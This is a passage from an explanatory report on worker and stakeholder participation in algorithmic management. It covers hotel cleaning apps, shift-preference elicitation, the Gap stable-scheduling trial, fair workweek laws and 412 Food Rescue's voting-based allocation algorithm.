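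The models of fair management did better, at 84 per cent, and were more consistent with each other. Most workers put reliability first and performance second, and gave seniority little or no weight. This ordering may depend on who took part, since the participants' average age was 29 and full-time workers gave seniority three times as much weight as part-timers did.

Lee and colleagues also interviewed three managers, who all preferred meeting everyone's wishes to the same extent over maximising the total, as the Munich formula does. No participants worked a schedule based on the models, so the study tested a way of collecting preferences and not the effect of using them.

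### Hotel housekeepers and the order of rooms

Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Wellbeing*, studied an app already in use that tells hotel room attendants which rooms to clean. They gave the app the pseudonym UpKeep to protect the participants. Together with a trade union, they held workshops and interviews with 75 attendants, all women and union members.

Before the app, attendants received a paper list each morning and chose their own order. Some liked to change the linen in all their rooms before going back to clean the bathrooms. Most versions of UpKeep that the participants used set the order for them. Some versions send attendants from floor to floor with a 400-pound (about 180-kilogram) cart. Supervisors can add urgent rooms at any time without giving a reason. One attendant described getting into trouble because the front desk had entered a request an hour late,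 which made it look as if she had ignored it.

The app also helped attendants keep count of their "credits", the points for each room that make up a day's work under their contract. It let them leave a written record when missing linen kept them from finishing a room.

Five attendants who knew the app well then helped to redesign it. All of them wanted to choose the order in which they cleaned rooms again. They also proposed a short explanation of why a room was urgent, a way to report why a room was unfinished, and a display of how heavy each assignment was, including the days since the last cleaning and the distance from the previous room. One attendant asked whether the app could stop supervisors from assigning more checkout rooms than the union contract allows. In the resulting mock-up, the "assign room" button turns grey at the limit. This would turn a clause of the contract into a hard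 constraint, so attendants would no longer have to file a grievance after each breach.

In the first round, some attendants suggested that new rooms should arrive as requests they could decline. When they saw the mock-up, they concluded that they could not use the decline button without risking their jobs. A refused room would also fall to a colleague, possibly a more junior one. They kept the option to decline only for work that required overtime.

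All the attendants wanted to choose the order in which they cleaned their rooms. UpKeep already allows this, but most hotels had left the feature switched off. Spektor and colleagues spoke only to attendants, so they could not establish the hotels' reasons. The front desk may want the rooms of arriving guests cleaned first, in which case the fixed order puts the users' needs ahead of the attendants'. Workers have won changes to some other settings. At some hotels, union efforts ended automatic assignments outside an attendant's usual block of rooms. At others, attendants persuaded managers to stop using a version that showed only one room at a time.

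### Drivers, employees and employers

Workers who design a system may also consider the people they serve. In *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) held focus groups and design sessions with 24 drivers, most of whom drove for Uber. The platforms hid a passenger's destination until pick-up, so drivers could not tell whether a trip would pay. Most of the drivers who wanted more information asked only for the trip's direction and approximate length. One explained that showing the exact destination could worsen discrimination against certain neighbourhoods in Chicago.

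The drivers also redesigned Uber's bonuses, which pay for completing a set number of trips. A driver who completes 98 per cent of them gets no bonus. One driver suggested a menu that would let drivers choose the kinds of trip they wanted, such as airport runs or late nights, while Uber set the bonus according to expected demand. Others wanted to pool their data to check whether new drivers receive better offers. They wanted the pool to be anonymous because they feared the platforms would retaliate.

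No platform managers took part in these sessions. Park, Ahn and colleagues argue in *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management* that designs centred on employees are unrealistic unless the firm accepts them too. In their workshops, 24 employees, 6 employers, 11 personnel managers and 9 experts on AI and business discussed AI that evaluates performance. Because employees might not speak freely in front of employers, participants could choose individual sessions, and a moderator relayed arguments between the groups.

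Park and colleagues identified five tensions, including ones over fairness, accuracy and transparency. Employees wanted a fair procedure, but a personnel manager replied that the purpose of evaluating staff is the firm's growth. More accurate predictions may require intrusive monitoring, data on traits such as gender, or a lot of staff time. Employees also wanted to know the evaluation criteria, but managers expected them to exploit this knowledge, for instance by sending an email every five minutes if the system counted emails.

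The groups had a similar dispute over explanations of individual results. Employees wanted them, but the experts warned that explanations can present a correlation as a cause, and employers feared that they would expose the system's errors. The remaining tension was between productivity and humane treatment.

The groups did agree on some remedies, including human review of the results, outside audits and partial disclosure of the criteria. Agreement was easier than it would be inside a firm, because most participants had never experienced such a system and nobody had to carry out the remedies.

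### Problems with collecting preferences

Workers' preferences go out of date, but in the Munich procedure the questionnaire is one of five preparatory steps that a firm needs to carry out only once. A worker who later injures her back could go on receiving the heavy jobs she used to like. Haid and colleagues include a feedback form after each schedule, which can correct the data, but it is optional. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the whole elicitation, since workers' views may change as they learn what is possible. That would take more of the workers' time, and they may stop taking part if the schedules do not improve.

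A questionnaire can also leave out what matters most to a worker. The questions at the hinge firm were based on the characteristics of the jobs, so an employee who cared most about working with a particular colleague could not say so. That employee still had to tick the boxes, and the completed form would look like a full account of their wishes. In *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), published by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body, Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher who worked on the Munich project, gives the example of a worker who badly wants a certain shift pattern but can only enter preferences about tasks. Interviewing workers before writing the questions, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

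An employer could avoid questionnaires and infer preferences from records, such as which shifts people accept or swap. This saves time and keeps the data current. But someone who accepts every night shift may need the money and hate the hours. Unruh objects that even if the predictions are accurate, the system takes away the worker's act of choosing. The tool by Lee and colleagues also infers preferences, but from answers that workers give for this purpose, and it lets them reject the resulting weights. Ten of the 25 workers rejected their schedule weights.

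Workers' answers about shifts and tasks can reveal illness, family problems or religious practice. Unruh, Haid and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry*, warn that firms could misuse such data to measure performance, and that employees can hardly consent freely when their employer is asking. The later Munich procedure recommends that workers enter an ID number instead of a name. This keeps colleagues from accidentally learning someone's answers, but the firm must match the numbers to names to publish the schedule, so it can still identify who gave each answer.

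Limited points also give workers a reason to misstate their preferences. Suppose the worker in the example above competes for job A with a colleague who ticked the same options. Whoever loses gets job C, which scores 60 for the worker and 50 for the colleague. The program gives job A to the colleague, because the total is then 100 + 60 = 160, compared with 100 + 50 = 150 if the worker gets it.

The worker can reverse this result without changing her preferences. Both jobs offer strategic planning and little travel, so the points she gives these don't affect which job she gets. If she moves 30 of them to type of work and team, where only job A matches her choices, her score for job C falls to 30. The total is now 150 if she gets job A and 130 if her colleague does, so the program gives it to her.

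The limit of 100 points stops people from claiming that everything is vital, but it does not stop this manoeuvre. The risk of a bad result may deter the worker. A job with the right type of work and team, but with constant travel and no planning, would now score 70 for her instead of 40, and she might get it. The risk is greatest when she doesn't know which jobs and rivals she faces. In a team of 15 who see the plan every week, people would soon have a good idea of both. The 2022 version of the tool has no safeguard against the manoeuvre, and openness about the rules, which Unruh and colleagues recommend, makes it easier. Several participants in Park and colleagues' workshops thought that if people can game a system, its designers have done their work badly.

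### Whether being asked gives workers autonomy

TUM's project page, *Human Preference-Aware Optimization System (HPAO)*, presents the Munich system as strengthening employees' autonomy. Unruh is more cautious in her essay for IFOW. By autonomy she means workers' control and discretion over their daily work, and she suggests that a system that considers their preferences might give them more autonomy than one that ignores them. But she argues that asking workers for their preferences is not enough, because they may still have no say in whether the firm uses an algorithm, what it is for and how it works.

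The prototype illustrates her point. Workers state their preferences, the program proposes several schedules, and the manager picks one. A worker who gets an unwanted job may also be unable to learn why. In *Explainability in AI-Based Scheduling*, Haid, Tran and Fottner (2025) acknowledge that their earlier algorithm could not explain its decisions. Without an explanation, the worker cannot tell whether the cause was a missing qualification, a colleague's points or the manager's choice.

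The effect of scheduling software depends largely on what it replaces. When the hotel attendants had a paper list, they decided the order of their work themselves and did not need a preference form. An app that asked for their preferred order and then imposed another would still leave them with less control than before. But informal arrangements can also be unfair. Unruh and colleagues point out that when a team draws up its own rota, the same members may be outvoted every time and get the hardest shifts, and that a manager who draws it up may have favourites. For these workers, a program that counts everyone's points could be an improvement.

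Unruh wants firms to involve workers from the time they design or buy a system, and to elicit workers' preferences as part of that process. The project's main result was a German-language guide, according to TUM's *Handbook “Preference-based shift allocation in logistics” is available now*. The guide is for companies, developers, employees and members of works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm.

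## Gap stores: an experiment with stable schedules

The Munich and hotel projects showed what some workers want from a schedule, but did not measure how providing it would affect the employer. A trial at Gap, the American clothing chain, measured how steadier hours affected the company. From November 2015 to August 2016, managers in 19 Gap stores tried to make their staff's shifts more regular, and researchers compared the results with those of nine other stores.

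### How the software sets hours

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retail chain typically builds a schedule. The chain starts with the store's sales or customer traffic from the same week of the previous year, and adjusts for business trends and the weather. A second formula converts the expected sales into hours of work. The software gives these hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to their stated availability. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so each gets only a few hours.

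At Gap, only 5 per cent of the hourly staff worked full time. The software did not schedule people at times when they had said they could not work, but they often had no control over when they did work. If a store exceeded its budgeted hours, an email to the whole district highlighted its name in red. Similar methods have spread beyond shops. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) describes how software designed to minimise labour costs and maximise productivity produces erratic hours in a growing number of industries.

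The software counts every hour of payroll but leaves out several problems that irregular hours cause the store. Staff with changing shifts arrive late more often and know less about the stock, so they may tell a customer that an item has sold out when it is on the wrong shelf. Some quit, and the store has to train replacements. Others take a second job, as 49 per cent of Gap's part-timers had done, and then cannot come in at short notice. Managers also lose time fixing the schedule. One said this took three to four hours a week before the trial and an hour and a half once shifts were regular. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with managers, so it is a better guide to what the problems are than to how large they are.

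Suppose that a store can cover a week with an irregular schedule of 400 staff hours or a regular one of 404. At $15 an hour, the irregular schedule costs $6,000 and the regular one $6,060, so a program that minimises payroll picks the irregular one. If lateness, mislaid stock and resignations cost the store another $300 under the irregular schedule and $100 under the regular one, the full costs are $6,300 and $6,160. The schedule that looks cheaper on payroll then costs $140 more overall. The mistake can also repeat, because if thin staffing reduces sales this year, next year's forecast starts from a lower figure and the store gets fewer hours again.

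Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the weekly variation in paid hours at Gap, although retailers commonly assume that irregular demand makes irregular hours unavoidable. Store managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, because it changed deliveries and promotions after they had published their schedules. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to add 100 to 150 hours of work, at four days' notice, to prepare for a visit by company leaders.

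### The trial

The managers of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago agreed to take part. Three of these stores had already tested the new practices and kept them. The researchers assigned the other 25 at random, 16 to the new practices and nine to the control group. Managers in the 19 treated stores undertook to do five things, as far as business allowed:

- use standard start and end times for shifts
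- give each person similar days and times from week to week
- offer a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week
- let staff swap shifts through a phone app
- add sales staff at regular times when the store had too few, which the researchers' analysis recommended for 13 of the 19 stores

The control stores had also just changed their scheduling. In October 2015, Gap told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The trial could therefore measure only what the five practices added to these two policies.

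Gap enforced the ban on on-call shifts by changing its software so that managers could not enter them, and the practice ended immediately. The notice rule depended on managers, who published about 90 per cent of schedules on time, excluding three stores where managers changed constantly and compliance was very low. The five trial practices required even more effort from managers, who had to override the software because it still generated schedules as before.

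Schedules became only a little steadier. The chance that two of a person's scheduled shifts started in the same hour was 34 per cent with the new practices and 29 per cent without them. After publication, 41 per cent of shifts had their start or end moved by at least 15 minutes, compared with 46 per cent without the new practices. Over the trial as a whole, people were no more likely to be scheduled for the same days each week. The 77 people who received the soft guarantee went from an average of 21 hours a week to 26, but most part-timers gained no hours.

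### Two sets of results

Sales rose even so. The 2018 report puts the increase at 7 per cent, or about $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks, while the added sales staff cost about $31,200. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, published a later analysis of the same trial in the journal *Management Science*, with a smaller increase in sales:

| | 2018 report | 2022 analysis |
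|---|---|---|
| Sales | +7% (median) | +3.3% |
| Labour | no overall figure | −1.8% |
| Productivity (sales per hour of work) | +5% | +5.1% |

The 7 per cent is a change in median sales, which a few exceptional weeks or stores hardly affect. The 3.3 per cent comes from an "intent-to-treat" analysis, which compares all the stores assigned to the new practices, including any whose managers changed very little, with all the control stores. This preserves the random assignment but understates the effect of the practices where managers follow them.

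The 2022 figures are also consistent with each other, since a 3.3 per cent rise in sales and a 1.8 per cent fall in labour would raise sales per hour by about 5.1 per cent. The 2018 figures don't combine this way, because the productivity gain is an average ($6.20 an hour, when stores averaged $125) and the sales gain is a median. The 2022 figures are therefore safer to quote.

Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* gives a third number, an estimated 16.4 per cent rise in productivity after allowing for how closely stores followed the practices. Equitable Growth is a research organisation that helped to fund the trial, as did Gap. The 16.4 per cent figure is less reliable than the 5.1 per cent because managers decided how far to comply, and good managers may have had both steadier schedules and better sales.

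Treated stores sold to a larger share of the people who came in, and sold more to each of them. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* quotes Kesavan's explanation from *The New York Times* that managers gave the steadier hours to their most experienced people. Overall staff turnover did not fall, but fewer experienced staff left. Since the stores adopted the five practices together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. In 13 of the stores, the extra sales staff might have raised sales even without steadier schedules. None of the headline figures measures profit, and the 2018 report did not count the time managers spent introducing the changes.

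### Effects on the staff

For the *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff before and during the trial. At the start, staff slept an average of 6.2 hours on days they worked and 7.9 on days off. About half had recently struggled to afford enough food or balanced meals.

Staff rated the quality of their sleep 6 to 8 per cent higher under the new practices. Sleep quality was the only one of seven outcomes to improve significantly in every version of the analysis. Evidence on stress, physical symptoms and money problems was mixed, and the trial had no clear overall effect on severe food insecurity or conflict between work and family. But stress fell by 15 per cent among parents and 9 per cent among people with a second job.

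The sleep result could be partly due to chance, since testing seven outcomes makes it more likely that one will improve by luck. Only 48 per cent of staff answered the survey, and those in treated stores knew about the new practices. But *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) found the same link between unstable schedules and poor sleep among more than 16,000 service workers. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers’ unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* argues that the trial probably understates the possible gain, because the control stores had also ended on-call shifts and short notice of schedules.

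The fall in labour did not benefit all staff. Equitable Growth attributes it to fewer late arrivals, not to cuts in scheduled hours. But the 2018 report found that managers scheduled people for about an hour less per week under the new practices, and that people then worked about 20 minutes less than scheduled. Some of the reduction was voluntary, because staff used the app to give away shifts they did not want. However, about half of the part-timers wanted more hours, and working less reduced their pay.

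### When a constraint raises profit

A constraint takes options away, so it cannot improve the best score a program can reach. In the example above, a rule requiring regular shifts adds $60 to the payroll. If the store still ends up $140 better off, payroll was the wrong thing to minimise. The Gap trial suggests that the software's goal there likewise did not match the owner's interests. Even Jensen, who wanted firms to pursue market value alone, would have had reason to welcome the steadier schedules.

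Suppose instead that regular shifts saved the store only $40 a week in lateness, mislaid stock and resignations. The rule would then cost the owner $20 more than it saved, and a firm interested only in profit would reject it, however much the staff valued regular hours. The trial doesn't show how to resolve that kind of conflict. It also covered only one chain, so it can't establish how often steadier hours save more than they cost. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that staff turnover depends on several factors, including local workforce conditions.

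Gap did not commit to the new practices. HuffPost reported that Gap planned to offer staff a shift-swapping app. By the end of the trial, the company had cut the notice period from two weeks to ten days, except in stores covered by San Francisco's scheduling law. It did start offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring more people.

Williams and colleagues suggest why a firm might keep a schedule that loses it money. Headquarters can meet a quarterly target quickly by cutting hours, while the lost sales come later and nobody traces them to the schedule. Near the end of the trial, Gap gave payroll limits more weight when it assessed store managers. Adopting the practices across the chain might also have required new software.

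### Laws that require notice

Several American cities and the state of Oregon have passed "fair workweek" laws, which mostly apply to large retail and food chains. They typically require two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. They also restrict "clopenings", in which the same person closes at night and opens the next morning, and require employers to offer new hours to current staff before hiring part-timers. In a scheduling program, the notice rule would be a soft constraint, because the employer can break it by paying the worker an amount set by law. An employer who doesn't expect to be caught may treat that amount as zero.

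Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, surveyed more than 87,000 hourly workers over seven years. They compared changes in five places that introduced such laws with changes elsewhere:

| | Before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with at least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points |
| Workers with clopenings | 45% | −8 points |
| Workers with late changes to shift times | 65% | −7 points |
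| Workers with cancelled shifts | 15% | No clear effect |
| Workers with on-call shifts | 24% | No clear effect |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | No clear effect |

The researchers found no sign that employers cut wages or benefits to compensate. The effects varied widely between places. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York and by 5 in Philadelphia. New York has imposed the largest penalties, which suggests that enforcement matters, although the researchers did not measure enforcement directly. In Chicago, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, late changes or cancellations rose slightly and weekly hours fell slightly.

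*The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, by Kwon and Raman, uses the records of seven retail chains in Los Angeles, whereas surveys rely on workers' memories. After the city's law took effect in 2023, the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9 to 34.8 per cent. Start times and weekly hours became no more consistent, so workers had earlier notice of schedules that were still irregular. The sales gains at Gap are therefore weak evidence that notice laws pay for themselves, because the treated and control stores there had the same notice policy.

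Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, studied New York's law for fast-food workers and found no effect on employment in the sector, although opponents of the laws often predict fewer jobs. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* explains that the penalty for cutting a shift encourages employers to schedule fewer people, while the penalty for adding one encourages them to schedule more. One study in Schneider and colleagues' review found more involuntary part-time work under four of the laws, but the reviewers doubt that it correctly identified which workers the laws covered.

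The focus on large chains leaves out many workers. In *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, Farkas (2025) examined the records of nearly a million employees and found that unpredictable schedules were widespread at small shops, restaurants and bars too.

### Managers who override the software

Before the trial, Gap's managers had been editing the software's schedules, partly because the software ignored differences in skill. Headquarters discouraged these edits, and some people there dismissed the managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", an idea that software vendors promoted.

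Managers elsewhere also often override scheduling software. Williams and colleagues cite research at another retailer, where managers edited 70 per cent of schedules. Indeavor's *Workforce Analytics* cites a study in which managers overrode the software on 84 per cent of 99 million shifts, though Indeavor sells scheduling software and has an interest in blaming overrides on poor data. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes warehouse managers who repeatedly rejected an AI system's staffing recommendations. These reports suggest that many managers do more than approve whatever the software recommends.

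We can't tell from the number of overrides whom they benefit. At Gap, managers used them to give staff steadier hours, but a manager can also use them to stay within a payroll budget. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* studied changes that managers at a large retailer made to forecasts, rather than schedules. These changes helped when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. Gap's store managers knew who was good at the till, which the software did not take into account, but they also had to keep their store's name out of the red.

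## 412 Food Rescue: an allocation rule chosen by its stakeholders' votes

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops, caterers and other donors and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, an employee called a dispatcher picks a recipient, and a volunteer who finds the job on the charity's app drives the food there. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, recipients, volunteers and staff made much of the decision about how much each goal should count, which managers or researchers had made in the hospitals.

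On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the food, because dispatchers often chose whoever was convenient or came to mind. Any rule for the software would have to weigh recipients' need against volunteers' driving distance, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas and sending food to the nearest recipient can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less.

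### Modelling each person's judgement

The researchers worked for a year with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were the charity's entire staff for matching donations, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six came from donors. Fifteen participants completed every session.

Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied what the charity's stakeholders considered fair. From the factors that people mentioned most, the *WeBuildAI* researchers kept eight with reliable data:

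- travel time
- the size of the recipient organisation
- the poverty rate in the neighbourhood it serves
- household income there
- access to fresh food there
- the time since its last donation
- its number of donations over three months
- the type of food

They left out the organisation's type and address, which might have prompted assumptions about its clients' race, gender or age.

Each participant then chose between two invented recipients 40 to 50 times, and a program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. The Pittsburgh participants said which recipient ought to get the food, so their models represent opinions about what is best for everyone. Lee and colleagues later used a similar method with shift workers, who instead said which schedules they wanted for themselves.

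Participants could also write a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. For the 14 people whose results the study reports, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of choices between new pairs, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 per cent. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 94 per cent. Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the learned model to represent them. One man preferred his own rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his choices and the learned model predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

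How people were asked also affected their answers. The rule one employee wrote herself favoured recipients in poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of daily operations and paid more attention to travel time. She chose the model learned from those comparisons, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

All four groups ranked distance among their three most important factors, and all favoured needier recipients. The staff gave far more weight to travel time and to when a recipient last received a donation than to anything else. The other groups weighted the factors fairly evenly, but gave little weight to the recipient organisation's size. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave need as much weight as travel time. One employee wondered whether the charity had been hearing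 mainly from the volunteers who complained.

### A vote on every donation

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. This voting rule, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for each position. If there are *m* recipients, a voter gives *m* − *k* points to the one in position *k*, so the last gets nothing. Here is an example with three voters and three recipients:

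| Recipient | Employee's model | Volunteer's model | Food pantry's model | Total with equal votes | Total if the employee counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1st (2 points) | 3rd (0) | 3rd (0) | 2 | **10** |
| Youth club | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) | 2nd (1) | **4** | 8 |
| Soup kitchen | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) | 3 | 3 |

Each recipient gets one first-place vote, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. If all votes carry equal weight, the youth club wins the Borda count, and nobody ranks it last.

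In Pittsburgh, the researchers weighted each group's votes by asking participants how much say each group should have and averaging the answers. Staff got 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Most participants put the staff first because they run the operation and know all of it. Almost everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least.

Each group's votes were then split evenly among its members. Three employees shared 46 votes out of 100, or about 15 each, while eight people from recipient organisations had 3 each. The last column of the table uses roughly this ratio, and the shelter wins although two of the three models rank it last. The staff cared most about travel time and the last donation, so their large share of the votes gave those factors more weight in the rule. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to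 food, trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's priorities, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

The vote used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left before the session in which participants checked their models. Four of those eight were donors, out of only six in the study.

The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with each one's Borda score and average rank in each group. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all participants welcomed this, since a dispatcher may know things that the models leave out, such as which recipient likes to make peach pies.

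### Comparison with past decisions

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
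| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm helped the charity reach poorer areas than the dispatchers had, while shortening volunteers' typical drive. The dispatchers' allocation was therefore not Pareto-optimal on these two measures.

The comparison probably favors the algorithm. It excluded recipients that were closed or could not handle the type of food, but it assumed that all the others would accept the donation and that a volunteer would turn up. In practice, dispatchers had to deal with refusals. An even spread is also easy to achieve, since picking recipients at random spread the food more evenly than the algorithm did.

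The comparison also does not show that the voting improved the results, because the researchers did not test a simple formula that one employee could have written using the same eight factors. Like the rule chosen by vote, such a formula would have avoided the dispatchers' habit of returning to familiar recipients, and it might have done as well.

By 2019 the researchers had built the tool into the charity's database system, but using it for live donations was still their next step. The results come from study sessions and past donations.

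### Arrow's theorem

Voting rules have flaws too. One is that majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle. If the food pantry's model in the example swapped the shelter and the youth club, two of the three models would prefer the shelter to the club, two would prefer the club to the soup kitchen, and two would prefer the soup kitchen to the shelter.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every such problem. If there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, no method of turning their rankings into a consistent group ranking meets all of these conditions:

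- if everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y
- the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two
- no single voter always gets their way

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose five models have equal votes. Three rank the shelter first, the youth club second and the soup kitchen third, and two rank the club first, the kitchen second and the shelter third. The club wins with 7 points to the shelter's 6. If the soup kitchen is closed that day, the software drops it from the list, and the shelter beats the club by 3 points to 2. Whether the shelter gets the food therefore depends on whether the soup kitchen is open, even though the kitchen would not get the food either way.

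### Comparing strength of preference

Arrow's proof applies to methods that use only rankings. A group could avoid its conclusion by adding up how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but this requires measuring everyone's preferences on the same scale. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

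In the Pittsburgh models, a participant who answers very consistently gets large weights, and one who wavers gets small ones, even if both care equally. Adding up the models' raw scores would therefore give consistent people more influence. The Borda count avoids this because everyone with the same number of votes hands out the same points. The Munich questionnaire's limit of 100 points per worker had a similar effect. However, the Borda count treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between 200th and 201st.

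Amartya Sen, another economist, answered scepticism like Robbins's by arguing that rough comparisons are often possible. We can tell without an exact scale that a pantry with empty shelves needs a delivery more than one that received a carload yesterday. The factors for poverty and past donations rely on such comparisons.

If a common scale does exist, one can calculate how much a voting rule might lose by ignoring it. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) does this by dividing the total benefit of the best option by that of the option the rule selects. For the Borda count with many voters, the ratio is at most

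*c* × (1 + e^−*c*) / (1 − e^−*c*)

where *c* measures how consistently people choose the option that benefits them more. If *c* is 2, people choose correctly about 88 per cent of the time when the difference is as large as the scale allows. The ratio is then at most 2.6, so the winner provides at least 38 per cent of the best possible total. If *c* is 5, the guarantee falls to about 20 per cent. More consistent voters make it weaker because hesitation is informative: people waver when two options are close, and someone who never wavers reveals only an order. These are worst cases, and a typical vote may lose much less.

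### When the models are wrong

In an ordinary election the ballots record what voters chose, but here they are predictions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. They assume that

probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to *φ*^*d*

where *d* is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and *φ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more accurate models. Under this assumption, a model easily swaps two recipients that are next to each other in the true ranking, but rarely two that are far apart.

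Kahng and colleagues prove that under the Borda count, if two recipients' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that such errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow the majority on each pair lack this guarantee, even when the majorities are large.

Suppose that 100 people rank several hundred recipients. Sixty put the shelter first and the youth club second, while 40 put the club first and the shelter last, so the shelter beats the club by 60 to 40. Now suppose that the models predict the order of these two correctly for only 45 of the 60, and for all of the 40. The club then beats the shelter by 55 to 45. The club wins the Borda count with both the actual and the predicted rankings. Swapping first and second place in a ranking moves only one point from the shelter to the club, whereas each of the 40 rankings with the shelter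 last gives the club hundreds more points than the shelter.

A stable result can still be bad. In this example, 60 of the 100 people prefer the shelter to the recipient that the Borda count reliably selects.

The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the list of factors omits something important, all the models may err in the same direction, and adding voters will not help. Unequal votes also weaken the protection against individual models' errors, because an error in one employee's model counts about five times as much as an error in a recipient's. Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90 per cent, somewhat higher than the 83 per cent average in the *WeBuildAI* tests.

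### Who was asked

The people who eat the food, who are the users in this case, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, for privacy reasons, and that they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The researchers recruited through the charity's email list and accepted people largely in the order they replied. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients and recruit more people from minorities in later work.

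Other projects have similar gaps. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects that involved stakeholders in designing AI. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and they mostly recruited people who would operate the system or supply its data. People the system would make decisions about took part less often.

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, warn against letting stand-ins speak for a whole group, whose members may disagree. They also object that models that vote on people's behalf become outdated, a problem the Munich questionnaire shares. One researcher they interviewed, who had worked on allocating resources, found that many stakeholders' priorities had changed by the end of the elicitation process.

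### Participation without power

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects, interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that most projects consulted people on details and left the important decisions to the designers. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example its factors or objective function. In 74, the project's leaders chose who took part, and none of the 80 let participants rule out AI altogether.

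By these standards, the Pittsburgh project gave its participants a lot of influence. They met the researchers several times, shaped the list of factors, set their own weights and decided how to divide the votes. But the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, and the sessions were about how it should work. The reviewers' finding that no project let participants reject AI is partly a result of their sample, which included only papers that described the design of an AI system. A project that ended with a refusal might never have produced such a paper.

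The more serious objection is that participation can make a system look legitimate without giving people power over it. In Pittsburgh, eight participants came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The charity may deserve this goodwill, but it would benefit from it even if dispatchers ignored the recommendations, which participants had no way to enforce.

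Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed replied that limited participation is better than none. Participants have limited time, and nobody can vote on a hundred deliveries a day. Delgado and colleagues answer that participation can be worse than none if it exploits people's time or replaces a more meaningful say. Neither argument settles the matter for 412 Food Rescue, where much depends on what people can do if they dislike the result. Donors can withdraw their food and volunteers their time, so the charity has reason to listen to them. The people who eat the food have no such leverage. Employees who depend on their wages may also find it hard to leave, which is one reason unions prefer to bargain over such weights.

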